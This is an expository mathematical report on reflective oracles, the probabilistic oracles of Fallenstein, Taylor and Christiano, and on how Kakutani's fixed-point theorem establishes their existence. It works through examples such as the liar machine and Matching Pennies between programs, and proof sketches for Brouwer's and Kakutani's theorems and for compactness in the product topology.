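# Kakutani's fixed-point theorem in the existence proof for reflective oracles

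## Machines that predict each other, and what a reflective oracle is

A reflective oracle is a mathematical device that answers questions about the output of computer programs, including programs that consult the same device. These are yes-or-no questions, roughly "does this program return 1 with probability greater than 0.4?", and the oracle may answer some of them at random. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced the notion and proved that such oracles exist. Their proof uses an infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a result about set-valued maps that game theorists also use to show that games have equilibria. Like other oracles in the theory of computation, a reflective oracle is an idealisation that no one could build. It lets theorists describe perfectly rational agents whose surroundings contain other equally capable agents.

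### Two programs that play Matching Pennies

In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second player wins it if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues suppose that both players are Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer program) with unlimited computing power, and that each has complete information about the state of the world when it starts to deliberate, including its opponent's source code. Both machines are deterministic, so there is a fact about which side each will play, and a perfect reasoner with all that information ought to be able to work it out.

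Two programs cannot predict each other just by running each other's code, which is the obvious method. Player one simulates player two, the simulated player two simulates player one, and so on forever, so neither program ever chooses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) finds the same pattern in *The Princess Bride*, where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by reasoning about what Westley will think Vizzini thinks about Westley.

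A cleverer method that predicted correctly by analysing the code, without a simulation, would not help, because no pair of correct predictions is consistent. If both players choose heads, the second player has predicted heads and should have chosen tails to win. If the first player chooses heads and the second tails, the first has predicted tails and should have chosen tails too. The other two cases are the same with heads and tails swapped. Deterministic players therefore cannot both predict correctly and both play to win, however fast or ingenious the machines are.

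Letting each program contain a full copy of the other does not cause the trouble, even though it sounds as if each would have to be longer than itself. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that for any computable procedure that takes a program's text as one of its inputs, some program carries out the procedure on its own text. Such a program can store a description of most of itself as data and use that description twice, once to reproduce its instructions and once to reproduce the stored data, which together make up its complete text. The same technique gives two programs access to each other's code. *Kleene's amazing second recursion theorem* (2010) traces the result to a short 1938 note, in which Stephen Kleene proved it in the last two lines of a section.

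Economists had encountered the problem well before 2015. In a passage from *Modeling Rational Players* that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, Binmore (1987) imagined that players begin the game by exchanging their Gödel numbers, which encode their complete programs. A perfectly rational machine should then be able to predict the others, and a universal Turing machine can do so because it can run any program it is given. But Binmore wrote that it cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". He considered perfect rationality an unattainable ideal in this sense.

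Even an onlooker can't always predict a program by running it, because running it reveals its output only if it stops. Computability theorists handle this with a standard idealisation called a halting oracle, which answers whether any given ordinary Turing machine ever stops. An onlooker with a halting oracle can predict every ordinary machine by asking whether it halts and, if so, running it to the end. But the oracle covers only machines that do not use it, so it no longer covers the two players once they use it themselves. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, identify this as the obstacle to a theory of agents whose environment contains agents as powerful as themselves. A stronger oracle can cover machines that use the first one, but it does not cover players who use the stronger oracle.

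The same ladder appears in the theory of prediction. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method that forecasts the next bit of a sequence by weighing all the programs that might be producing it, with more weight on shorter programs. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes what happens when the method is given a deterministic oracle A. A machine with A can approach the probabilities of the best predictor for the hypotheses that A makes available in the limit, but it cannot compute them. A machine with A′, the halting oracle for machines that use A, can compute them. But A′ also makes more hypotheses available, and a machine with A′ cannot compute the best predictor for this larger class.

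### Mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium

Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by letting the players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, such as heads with probability 0.7 and tails with probability 0.3. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. The players' strategies together determine each player's expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

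A strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies if no alternative would give the player a higher expected payoff. Against an opponent who plays heads with probability 0.7, the first player in Matching Pennies wins with probability 0.7 by choosing heads and 0.3 by choosing tails, so the only best response is to choose heads with certainty. More generally, a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every action it plays with positive probability does at least as well as any other action. If two actions tie for best, any mixture of them is a best response.

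A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. If Uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) is player i's expected payoff when i plays sᵢ and the others play s₋ᵢ, then the profile is an equilibrium when Uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy t. Matching Pennies has a single equilibrium, in which both players choose each side with probability one half. Neither player can then raise their expected payoff by changing strategy, even if they know the other's strategy.

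Fallenstein and colleagues accept the randomness but object that game theory treats players differently from everything else. A problem in game theory has to list its players, but in the real world a player is a physical object, as much a part of the environment as a rock or a cloud, and there is no such list. Wyeth and colleagues also object that a player who forms beliefs from experience and acts on them has no evident reason to end up at any particular equilibrium. In the 2015 paper, Fallenstein and colleagues therefore treat the opponent as one program among others in the environment, and look for an oracle that lets a machine reason about that environment as a whole.

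### Oracle machines and their queries

A probabilistic oracle machine is a Turing machine with two extra instructions. One flips a coin that comes up heads with any rational probability the program specifies. The other puts a question to an oracle O and receives 0 or 1, and the oracle's answer may itself be random. (Later papers tend to supply a tape of random bits instead of the coin, which makes no difference to anything below.)

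A question to the oracle O is a pair (M, p), where M is a probabilistic oracle machine and p is a rational number between 0 and 1. The question is whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p when run with O itself. Fallenstein and colleagues call the pair a query only if M, run with O, halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1. The condition has to mention O because a machine can consult the oracle and loop forever on one of the two answers, so it may halt with one oracle and not with another. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) adds a third component, an input x for the machine, but one can always write x into the machine's starting state and use pairs.

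A machine can approximate the probability that M returns 1 as closely as needed by querying the oracle about thresholds. It starts with p = 1/2, then tries 3/4 or 1/4 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval. Ten queries narrow the interval to a width of 1/1024. If a threshold exactly equals the probability, the oracle may answer either way, but the search still converges to the right number. For each query, the machine gives the oracle M's description and gets one bit back without running M, which avoids an infinite regress of simulations within simulations.

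Separate calls to the oracle are independent events, even when they concern the same pair. If the oracle answers 1 to a certain query with probability 1/2, a machine that asks it twice and returns 1 only if both answers are 1 does so with probability 1/4. A machine that needs a single settled answer has to ask once and store the result. Because calls are independent, the oracle is completely described by the probability a(M, p) that it answers 1 to each query (M, p). The function a is the oracle's answer table. So finding an oracle means finding a suitable collection of numbers between 0 and 1.

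### The reflection conditions

Write P(M = 1) for the probability that M returns 1 when it runs with O. For machines that halt with probability 1, an oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query (M, p):

- if P(M = 1) > p, then a(M, p) = 1;
- if P(M = 1) < p, then a(M, p) = 0.

So the oracle answers correctly, and with certainty, whenever the probability lies strictly on one side of the threshold. In a tie, when P(M = 1) equals p exactly, neither condition applies, and a(M, p) may be any number from 0 to 1. No reflective oracle could exist without this freedom, because a machine can query the oracle about its own output and return the opposite of the answer. An oracle is reflective on a set R of queries if the conditions hold for every query in R.

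The conditions are easy to meet for a machine that doesn't consult the oracle. If M returns 1 with probability 1/3, the oracle must answer 1 at every threshold below 1/3 and 0 at every threshold above it, and any answer is allowed at 1/3 itself. For a machine that does consult the oracle, P(M = 1) depends on the answer table, so the table's entries must satisfy the conditions jointly.

Suppose a machine M queries the oracle on (M, 1/2) and returns the answer, and let x = a(M, 1/2). Then P(M = 1) = x. A value such as x = 0.8 fails, because M would return 1 with probability 0.8, which is above the threshold of 1/2, so the oracle should have answered 1 with certainty. The values x = 0, x = 1 and the tie x = 1/2 all pass, so the conditions don't determine a unique table.

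The 2015 paper modifies the second condition to cover machines that may run forever. It replaces P(M = 1) < p with P(M ≠ 0) < p, so the oracle must answer 0 only if the probability of a 1 would be below p even when every run that doesn't return 0 is counted as a 1. Equivalently, the oracle must answer 0 if P(M = 0) > 1 − p, which is the form Leike and colleagues use in their definition.

Let M return 1 with probability 0.3, return 0 with probability 0.5, and never halt with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 at thresholds below 0.3 and 0 at thresholds above 0.5. Between these bounds, Leike and colleagues let it answer anything at each threshold separately. Kusum and Wyeth and colleagues are stricter and require a single number q between 0.3 and 0.5, with the answer 1 at all thresholds below q and 0 at all thresholds above it, as though M returned 1 with probability q. If M halts with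 probability 1, the two bounds are equal and the versions agree.

Access to a reflective oracle is not enough to solve the halting problem. Leike and colleagues proved that no single probabilistic oracle machine can tell whether a program halts for every program and every reflective oracle, even if it only has to be right more than half the time. They attribute this to the oracle's random answers, which remove enough information that halting remains undecidable.

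### The existence theorem

It is far from obvious that any answer table meets all the conditions at once. There are infinitely many machines, any of them may ask about any other or about itself, and a correction to one entry changes the behaviour of every machine that consults it, and with that the correct values of further entries. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved the following in 2015:

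1. There is a reflective oracle.
2. For any oracle O and any set R of queries, there is an oracle O′ that is reflective on R and that answers every query outside R with the same probabilities as O.

Fallenstein and Taylor were then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, and Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley. MIRI announced the paper in *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, dated 28 April 2015. A shorter version went to a workshop on logic and rationality in Taipei that October, and the extended version has the full proof in an appendix. Leike and colleagues cite that appendix for the theorem, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the theorem with the same credit.

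The second part includes the first as the case where R is the set of all queries, which leaves no entries outside R to preserve. When R is smaller, the entries outside it can be filled in arbitrarily, even with false answers, and the entries inside R can still be made correct about the machines as they run with O′. If a query in R is about a machine that consults one of the false entries, O′ has to predict what that machine does after receiving the false answer.

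The wording of the second part has a small problem. Whether a pair counts as a query depends on whether its machine halts with a given oracle, but R is chosen before O′ is known, and a machine that halts with O may loop with O′. The proof in the appendix avoids this problem by establishing the modified conditions, those that use P(M ≠ 0), which make sense even for machines that don't halt.

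## Why some answers must be random

An oracle that covers all machines must cover those that ask it about their own output and then do the opposite of what it answers. *Topological truth predicates* (Benya Fallenstein, 2014), an online post that preceded the joint paper, describes a machine that asks its oracle whether it will output heads or tails, and outputs heads if and only if the answer is tails. Any definite answer about this machine's output is wrong. A reflective oracle instead answers questions about the probability of an output, and the reflection conditions then leave it exactly one consistent way to answer, which is at random.

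### The liar machine

Fix a rational threshold p. The liar machine L puts the query (L, p) to the oracle once, returns 0 if the answer is 1, and returns 1 if the answer is 0. It halts after a single call whichever answer it gets, so (L, p) is a legitimate query for every oracle. Let x = a(L, p) be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Since L returns 1 exactly when the oracle answers 0, P(L = 1) = 1 − x. There are three cases:

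- If 1 − x > p, the first reflection condition requires x = 1. But then 1 − x = 0, which is not greater than p.
- If 1 − x < p, the second condition requires x = 0. But then 1 − x = 1, which is not less than p.
- If 1 − x = p, there is a tie, and neither condition applies.

Only the tie is consistent, so x must equal 1 − p. With p = 0.9, for example, the oracle has to answer 1 with probability 0.1, and the machine then returns 1 with probability 0.9. A deterministic oracle answers 1 with probability 0 or 1, so it fails on this query whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. The papers treat only p = 1/2, and the solution for other thresholds is this report's own. At p = 1/2, the oracle must answer 0 or 1 with equal probability. Fallenstein and colleagues present this case as a version of the liar paradox and check that this answer is consistent. Leike and colleagues add that every reflective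 oracle must answer the query this way.

The oracle's answers can be correct even though L always does the opposite, because they are about the probability that L returns 1. Fallenstein and colleagues read the answer 1 as "the probability is at least p" and the answer 0 as "the probability is at most p". When the probability is exactly p, both statements are true. If the oracle answers that L returns 1 with probability at least 1/2 and L then returns 0, that one run doesn't refute the answer, just as a single tail doesn't refute the claim that a coin is fair.

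The liar machine L never flips a coin, so all the randomness in its output comes from the oracle. The oracle randomises its answers about L only at threshold 1/2. With p = 1/2, L returns 1 half the time, so the oracle must answer 1 with certainty to queries about L at threshold 0.49, and 0 with certainty at 0.51. In general, a machine that halts with probability 1 has only one probability of returning 1, so the oracle may randomise about it at no more than one threshold.

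Two machines can also force the oracle to answer randomly without either querying the oracle about itself. Let M return the oracle's answer to (N, 1/2), and let N return the opposite of the oracle's answer to (M, 1/2). M then plays the matching side in Matching Pennies, and N plays the mismatching side. If M returned 1 with probability above 1/2, the oracle would answer 1 about M, so N would always return 0. The oracle would then answer 0 about N, so M would always return 0, contradicting the assumption. A probability below 1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way, so M returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Since M copies the oracle's answer about N, that answer must be 1 with probability 1/2. The oracle may randomise about N only at a tie, so N also returns 1 with probability 1/2, and the oracle's answer about M must be random with the same probability. These are the probabilities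 in the game's only Nash equilibrium, where each player is indifferent between heads and tails.

### How self-reference sets the odds

Self-reference doesn't always require the oracle to randomise. The agreeing machine queries the oracle about its own output at threshold 1/2 and returns the answer unchanged. Its only solutions are the three already found, x = 0, x = 1/2 and x = 1. The solutions x = 0 and x = 1 are self-fulfilling predictions, and a deterministic oracle can make either one. The machine's definition gives no reason to prefer any of the three solutions.

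Most averages of these solutions are not solutions. An oracle that behaved like the x = 1 oracle with probability 0.7 and like the x = 0 oracle otherwise would have x = 0.7, which is not one of the three. So the possible values of x for a given machine can be isolated points. The answers that the conditions permit at a tie, however, fill the whole interval from 0 to 1, and this is the convexity that Kakutani's theorem needs.

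The two-call machine shows that the odds can be stranger than a fair coin. It puts the query about itself at threshold 1/2 to the oracle twice, and returns 1 only if both answers are 0. The calls are independent, so it returns 1 with probability (1 − x)². If this were above 1/2, x would have to be 1 and the machine would never return 1. If it were below 1/2, x would have to be 0 and the machine would always return 1. Hence

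(1 − x)² = 1/2, so x = 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.293.

This number is irrational, even though the machine flips no coins and uses only the threshold 1/2. The solutions for the agreeing machine and the two-call machine are worked out here.

The result depends on the two calls being separate. A machine that calls the oracle once, stores the answer and checks the stored bit twice is equivalent to the liar machine, so x is again 1/2. With k separate calls, all of which must return 0, the equation is (1 − x)ᵏ = 1/2. For ten calls x is about 0.067, and as k grows x approaches 0 but never reaches it.

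These examples rule out some simpler definitions of the oracle. No single rule for ties, such as tossing a fair coin whenever the probability equals the threshold, works for all the liar machines. The one with p = 1/4, for example, needs an answer of 1 with probability 3/4. The two-call machine also rules out restricting the oracle to rational probabilities. *Multibit reflective oracles*, an online post on a version of the oracle for machines with longer outputs, allows any probability from 0 to 1 at equality. It describes this as crucial for getting around diagonalization, the trick of building a machine that contradicts any prediction about it.

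*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the idea more loosely, as an oracle that randomises its output where it would otherwise run into paradoxes. The definition permits randomness at every tie, even when the machine in question never consults the oracle and there is no paradox, but it never requires it. The liar machine's response to the oracle's answer forces the tie and fixes the odds.

The probability that the oracle answers 1 to one query can also rule out ties in other queries. Suppose a machine asks the oracle about the two-call machine at threshold 1/2 and returns the answer. It returns 1 with probability 1 − 1/√2, which no rational threshold can equal. So the oracle must answer every query about this machine deterministically, even though the machine's own output is random.

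### Can a machine detect the tie?

The liar machine fails to produce a contradiction only because of the tie, but a machine that could detect ties would produce one. Suppose the oracle gave a third answer, "equal", whenever the probability was exactly the threshold. A machine could then ask whether its own probability of returning 1 is above 1/2, and return 0 on the answer "greater" and 1 on "less" or "equal". It would always return 0 if that probability were above 1/2, and always return 1 if it were 1/2 or below. Both cases are contradictory, so no oracle can reliably report ties (this argument is also worked out here). A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction because it has only two answers and can give either at a tie.

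A binary search doesn't supply the missing third answer, that the probability equals the threshold. Suppose a machine M returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle happens to answer 1 at the first threshold, 1/2. The oracle then answers 0 at every later threshold, and after ten queries the search has reached the interval from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/1024. A machine that returns 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/5000 would produce the same ten answers. More queries shrink the interval, but after any finite number of them, some probabilities slightly above 1/2 still fit all the answers. Each answer gives a bound that includes the threshold itself, so the search can locate the probability to any precision but can't prove that it equals 1/2.

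Wyeth and colleagues write that because of the randomisation the probability "cannot be determined exactly", and that this avoids diagonalization. This is true of the search, but a machine can also repeat the same query. If the queried machine halts with probability 1, the oracle answers with certainty whenever the probability differs from the threshold, so getting different answers to the same query proves that the probability equals the threshold. A machine can therefore sometimes prove a tie, and any reply to the objection must assume that the machine will act on that proof.

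Let T ask about itself at threshold 1/2 twice. If both answers are 1 it returns 0, and if both are 0 it returns 1, as a liar would. If the answers differ, T has found a tie, and it returns 1 to try to push its probability above 1/2. It returns 0 only when both answers are 1, so

P(T = 1) = 1 − x².

If this exceeded 1/2, x would have to be 1 and T would never return 1. If it were less than 1/2, x would have to be 0 and T would always return 1. The consistent value is x = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. T then finds the tie in about 41% of its runs and returns 1 in all of them, and it still returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2 overall, because the oracle's odds have shifted to compensate. If T returned 0 whenever the answers differed, it would be the two-call machine, whose solution is x ≈ 0.293. (The solution for T is worked here, as is the argument in the next two paragraphs.)

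The same compensation works for any machine that queries the oracle only about itself, at a single threshold p, and makes at most a fixed number of calls. Fallenstein and colleagues observe that the probability that a machine with a bounded number of calls returns 1 can be written as a polynomial in the oracle's answer probabilities, by listing every combination of answers to the calls. Here the only unknown is x, so the probability is a polynomial g(x). For the liar machine g(x) = 1 − x, and for T it is 1 − x².

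If g(0) ≤ p, the oracle can consistently use x = 0. If g(1) ≥ p, it can use x = 1. Otherwise g(0) > p and g(1) < p. Since g is a polynomial and therefore continuous, g(x) = p for some x between 0 and 1. This is a tie, so the oracle may use that x. The way the machine interprets the oracle's answers only changes the shape of g, so a consistent x always exists. When many queries depend on one another, finding a single crossing point is no longer enough, and the proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem instead.

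### Sampling the odds and computing them

A contradiction would require the machine's behaviour to jump as x changes, so that g skips over the threshold. One could try to produce such a jump by estimating x from a large sample. Suppose a machine asks about itself at threshold 1/2 1,001 times and returns the opposite of the majority answer. The curve g is very steep near x = 1/2, but it is still continuous. It decreases throughout and, by symmetry, passes through 1/2 at x = 1/2, so this is the only x where g equals 1/2 (worked here). At that value the majority is equally likely to go either way, so the machine returns each answer with probability 1/2, just as the liar machine does with a single call.

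A machine that could compute x, instead of sampling it, would produce the jump. Leike and colleagues use this in their proof that reflective oracles are not halting oracles. They assume that some machine could use every reflective oracle to decide halting, and they take a reflective oracle whose probabilities a machine with a halting oracle could compute to any chosen precision. They then build a machine T′ that computes, to within 1/3, the reflective oracle's probability of answering 1 to the query about T′ itself at threshold 1/2. T′ returns 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise.

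This procedure is deterministic, so T′ returns 1 with probability 0 or 1, and there is no tie at 1/2. The oracle must therefore answer with certainty, and an error of 1/3 is small enough to distinguish a probability of 0 from a probability of 1. T′ can then determine the oracle's answer and do the opposite. This is a contradiction, so the assumed machine doesn't exist. A similar argument shows that reflective oracles are not computable. The definition gives machines random answers with the right probabilities, and its consistency depends on machines being unable to determine those probabilities directly.

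Let D be a machine that returns nothing until it has proof. It keeps repeating the query about itself at threshold 1/2, while also asking about thresholds closer and closer to 1/2 on both sides. It returns 0 if an answer shows that its probability of returning 1 is above 1/2. It returns 1 if an answer shows that the probability is below 1/2, or if two answers at 1/2 differ, which reveals a tie. The polynomial argument doesn't apply to D because D has no fixed limit on its calls.

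D may also run forever, so take the stricter version of the conditions, in which the oracle treats every machine as returning 1 with some probability q. If q were above 1/2, D would eventually find that out and return 0, and if q were below 1/2 it would eventually return 1, so both are contradictory. That leaves q = 1/2. If the oracle randomised at that threshold, two answers would sooner or later differ, and D would return 1 with probability 1, which contradicts q = 1/2. The oracle must therefore give the same answer every time at threshold 1/2, either always 0 or always 1. D never finds its proof and never halts, and the conditions allow q = 1/2 for a machine that never halts. (This example is worked here.)

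A similar contradiction arises in ordinary computability theory. No computable function that always gives an answer can list all such functions, since adding 1 to the nth function's value at n gives a function missing from the list. Turing's universal machine avoids the contradiction because some of the programs it runs never halt. *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017) shows that with a reflective oracle there is a universal procedure that halts with probability 1 on every input. It can reproduce the output probabilities of every random yes-or-no procedure that uses the oracle and always halts.

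The post remarks that this seems to come even closer to the old contradiction. Suppose a machine takes an input n, runs the nth machine in the list on n, and returns the opposite bit. This machine is itself in the list, say at position e. If it returns 1 on input e with probability q, then q = 1 − q, so q = 1/2.

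## Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its conditions

With a single unknown answer probability, a consistent value exists because a continuous curve can't skip over the threshold. When many queries depend on one another, each has its own unknown probability, so the argument from a single curve no longer applies. Fixed-point theorems extend that argument to many unknowns. A fixed point of a function f is a point x with f(x) = x. Suppose f(a) is the table of answers that would be correct about the machines when they run with answer table a. A fixed point of f is then a table whose answers are correct about the machines when they run with that same table.

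### Brouwer's theorem

By Brouwer's theorem, the basic result of this kind, every continuous function from a simplex into itself has a fixed point. A simplex is a segment in one dimension, a triangle in two and a tetrahedron in three. In r dimensions it has r + 1 corners and consists of all weighted averages of them. In the one-dimensional case, if f is a continuous function from [0, 1] into itself, then f(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1, so it equals 0 somewhere by the intermediate value theorem.

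Higher dimensions need a further idea. Delatte (2022), in *The Kakutani–Glicksberg–Ky Fan fixed point theorem*, starts from Sperner's lemma. The lemma concerns a triangle cut into small triangles, with every corner in the subdivision labelled 0, 1 or 2. The three corners of the big triangle must have different labels, and corners along each of its sides may have only the labels of that side's two ends. Then an odd number of the small triangles, and so at least one, have all three labels. On a segment, the lemma reduces to the fact that a row of 0s and 1s that starts with 0 and ends with 1 must switch an odd number of times.

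To derive Brouwer's theorem from the lemma, we write each point of the triangle as a weighted average of the three big corners. We label each corner v of the subdivision with the number of a weight that is positive at v and no larger at f(v). Such a weight always exists because the weights add up to 1 at both points. The labels then satisfy the rule for the sides, so some small triangle has all three labels. As the subdivision gets finer, a subsequence of these triangles shrinks to a point where f increases none of the three weights. Since the weights still add up to 1, f leaves them all unchanged.

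Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous function, so it doesn't apply directly to oracles, whose correct answers jump. For the liar machine at threshold 1/2, the correct answer depends on x, the probability that the oracle answers 1. It is 1 with certainty when x is below 1/2 and 0 with certainty when x is above 1/2. At x = 1/2 any answer is allowed, so the correct answer isn't a single value.

### From functions to correspondences

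Kakutani (1941), in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, replaced the function with a correspondence, which assigns to each point x a set of points Φ(x). A fixed point of a correspondence is a point that belongs to its own set, so that x ∈ Φ(x). The theorem is as follows:

*Let K be a non-empty, compact and convex subset of a Euclidean space. Let Φ assign to each point of K a non-empty convex subset of K, and let Φ have a closed graph. Then there is a point x in K with x ∈ Φ(x).*

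A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. In a Euclidean space, a set is compact if it is closed and bounded. The proof uses the equivalent property that every sequence in K has a subsequence that converges to a point of K. The graph of Φ is the set of all pairs (x, y) with y ∈ Φ(x). It is closed if, whenever xₙ → x and yₙ → y with yₙ ∈ Φ(xₙ) for every n, the limit y belongs to Φ(x). Taking xₙ = x for every n shows that each set Φ(x) is then closed too.

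Kakutani calls a correspondence with this property "upper semi-continuous". He doesn't state in the theorem that the sets must be non-empty, but he relies on it in the proof, which begins by picking a point from some of them. If every Φ(x) contains exactly one point, the correspondence is an ordinary function, its graph is closed exactly when it is continuous, and the theorem becomes Brouwer's.

### The liar machine as a picture

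For the liar machine at threshold 1/2, let Φ(x) be the set of answer probabilities that the reflection conditions allow when the machine runs with an oracle that answers 1 with probability x:

- Φ(x) = {1} if x < 1/2;
- Φ(x) = [0, 1] if x = 1/2;
- Φ(x) = {0} if x > 1/2.

The graph runs along the top edge of the unit square from the left corner to the middle, drops straight to the bottom edge, and follows it to the right corner. Fixed points are where the graph meets the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). They meet only at (1/2, 1/2), on the vertical segment, which corresponds to the fair coin that the oracle has to use for this machine.

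Now suppose the oracle had to answer deterministically at the tie, so that Φ(1/2) = {0, 1}. The graph then keeps only the endpoints of its vertical segment. It is still closed, because the top edge approaches (1/2, 1), the bottom edge approaches (1/2, 0), and both points belong to the graph. But {0, 1} is not convex, and the diagonal passes through the gap between the endpoints, so Φ has no fixed point.

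Suppose instead that the oracle had to answer 1 at every tie, so that Φ(1/2) = {1}. Every set Φ(x) now contains a single point and is therefore convex. But the graph of Φ is not closed, because the points (1/2 + 1/n, 0) lie on it and their limit (1/2, 0) does not. Again, Φ has no fixed point.

At the tie, a closed graph requires Φ(1/2) to contain 1, the limit from the left, and 0, the limit from the right. Convexity then requires it to contain everything in between. The smallest set that satisfies both conditions is therefore the whole interval [0, 1], which is exactly what the definition of a reflective oracle allows.

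The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If Φ(1/2) = {1/2}, the graph is not closed, but x = 1/2 is still a fixed point. This is a coincidence, since the same fair-coin rule fails for liar machines at other thresholds.

The other hypotheses are needed too. If Φ(x) could be empty, we could set Φ(x) = {1} for x ≤ 0.4, Φ(x) = {0} for x ≥ 0.6, and Φ(x) = ∅ in between. The graph is closed and every set is convex, but there is no fixed point. If K didn't have to be convex, we could take K = {0, 1}, which amounts to considering only deterministic oracles. The liar's correspondence then swaps 0 and 1, so it has no fixed point. If K didn't have to be compact, the function that halves every number in (0, 1] would be a counterexample, because its only possible fixed point is 0, which is not in the interval.

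Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point but doesn't select one when there are several. For example, the agreeing machine's graph is the liar's graph flipped vertically, and it meets the diagonal at three solutions, 0, 1/2 and 1.

### How the proof works

Kakutani's proof approximates the correspondence by continuous functions, applies Brouwer's theorem to them, and then takes a limit. Let K be a simplex for now, which we subdivide more and more finely. The proof has four steps.

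1. At each corner v of the nth subdivision, pick any point of Φ(v) and call it fₙ(v). Inside each small simplex, let fₙ interpolate linearly between the values at the corners. This makes fₙ a continuous function from K into itself.
2. By Brouwer's theorem, fₙ has a fixed point xₙ. This point lies in some small simplex, so it is a weighted average of that simplex's r + 1 corners. Since fₙ is linear there, xₙ = fₙ(xₙ) is also the average, with the same weights, of the r + 1 points picked at those corners.
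3. Choose a subsequence along which the points xₙ, the weights and the picked points all converge. Compactness makes this possible. The small simplices shrink to nothing, so their corners converge to the same limit x as the points xₙ. Because the graph is closed, the limit of each sequence of picked points belongs to Φ(x).
4. The point x is a weighted average of these limits. Because Φ(x) is convex, it contains the average, so x ∈ Φ(x).

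One can follow all four steps on the liar machine. The nth subdivision cuts [0, 1] into 2ⁿ equal pieces of length h. At every corner except 1/2 there is only one point to pick. Pick 1 at the corner 1/2. Then fₙ equals 1 up to 1/2, falls in a straight line to 0 at 1/2 + h, and stays there. It meets the diagonal on the falling stretch, where 1 − (x − 1/2)/h = x, so

xₙ = (1/2 + h)/(1 + h).

This is 2/3 for n = 1, 0.6 for n = 2, about 0.556 for n = 3 and about 0.5005 for n = 10. The corners on either side of xₙ are 1/2 and 1/2 + h, and the points picked there are 1 and 0. As n grows, both corners approach 1/2 and both weights approach one half. Φ(1/2) contains 1 and 0 because the graph is closed, and it contains their average, 1/2, because it is convex. Step 3 would fail if Φ(1/2) were {1}, because 0 is missing, and step 4 would fail if it were {0, 1}, because the average is missing.

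Answer tables for n queries form a cube, so the theorem has to cover convex sets other than simplices. Kakutani encloses the set K in a larger simplex and uses a continuous map that sends every point of the simplex into K and leaves the points of K where they are. Delatte picks a point inside K and moves each outside point straight towards it until it reaches the boundary of K. Applying this map and then Φ gives a correspondence on the simplex that has a fixed point. The fixed point lies in K because all the sets Φ(x) do. The map therefore doesn't move it, so it is also a fixed point of Φ.

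### Two queries at once

With two queries, the graph is four-dimensional, but the reasoning is the same. The machines M and N play Matching Pennies by querying the oracle about each other at threshold 1/2. M returns the oracle's answer about N, and N returns the opposite of the oracle's answer about M. Let x and y be the probabilities that the oracle answers 1 about M and about N, respectively. Since M returns 1 with probability y, the correct x is 1 if y > 1/2 and 0 if y < 1/2. Since N returns 1 with probability 1 − x, the correct y is 1 if x < 1/2 and 0 if x > 1/2. If y = 1/2, any x from 0 to 1 is correct, and likewise for y if x = 1/2.

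Repeatedly correcting the answers from an arbitrary starting point may never lead to the solution. Starting from x = 1 and y = 1, the corrections give (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1), and then (1, 1) again. They cycle through the four corners of the square forever and never come near the solution, which is (1/2, 1/2). Kakutani's theorem avoids this difficulty because its proof shows that a point needing no correction exists without iterating the correspondence.

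Kakutani's first application of his theorem has the same form. Let U and V be closed sets of pairs (x, y), where x and y range over compact convex sets. Suppose that for each x the values of y with (x, y) in U form a non-empty convex set, and that for each y the values of x with (x, y) in V do too. Then U and V have a point in common. For the two machines, U contains the pairs in which the answer about N is correct, and V contains those in which the answer about M is correct. John von Neumann had proved this intersection theorem by a harder method that used integrals, and Kakutani used it to derive von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games.

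### Infinitely many queries

A reflective oracle has to be correct about infinitely many queries, and one can't always treat them in finite groups, because a machine M₁ may query the oracle about M₂, which queries it about M₃, and so on without end. The queries can be listed in a sequence, because each machine has a finite description and each threshold is a rational number. An answer table is therefore a point with infinitely many coordinates, one for each query, each between 0 and 1. The existence proof adds a number for each machine, its entry in the value table, and the combined list is still countable.

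With infinitely many coordinates, a closed and bounded set need not be compact, and even Brouwer's theorem can fail. An example is the set of tables whose entries tend to 0 along the list, where the distance between two tables is the largest difference between their entries. This set is closed, bounded and convex. The function f that moves every entry one place along the list and puts a 1 in the first place is continuous, since it preserves distances. But f has no fixed point in the set, because the first entry of a fixed point would be 1, so the second would be 1, and so on, and such entries don't tend to 0.

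The remedy is to use the product topology, a weaker notion of convergence in which a sequence of tables converges if the entry for each query converges, even if the entries converge at different rates. Applying f repeatedly to a table of zeros gives tables that begin with one 1, then two, then three, and these converge query by query to the table of all 1s. That table is a fixed point of f in the full set of tables, which is compact.

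Compactness follows from Tychonoff's theorem, by which any product of compact spaces, here intervals [0, 1], is compact in the product topology. For a countable list of queries, a diagonal argument shows this directly. Any sequence of tables has a subsequence along which the entry for query 1 converges. That subsequence has a further subsequence along which the entry for query 2 converges, and the same holds for each later query in turn. Every entry then converges along the diagonal sequence, which consists of the first table of the first subsequence, the second table of the second, and so on.

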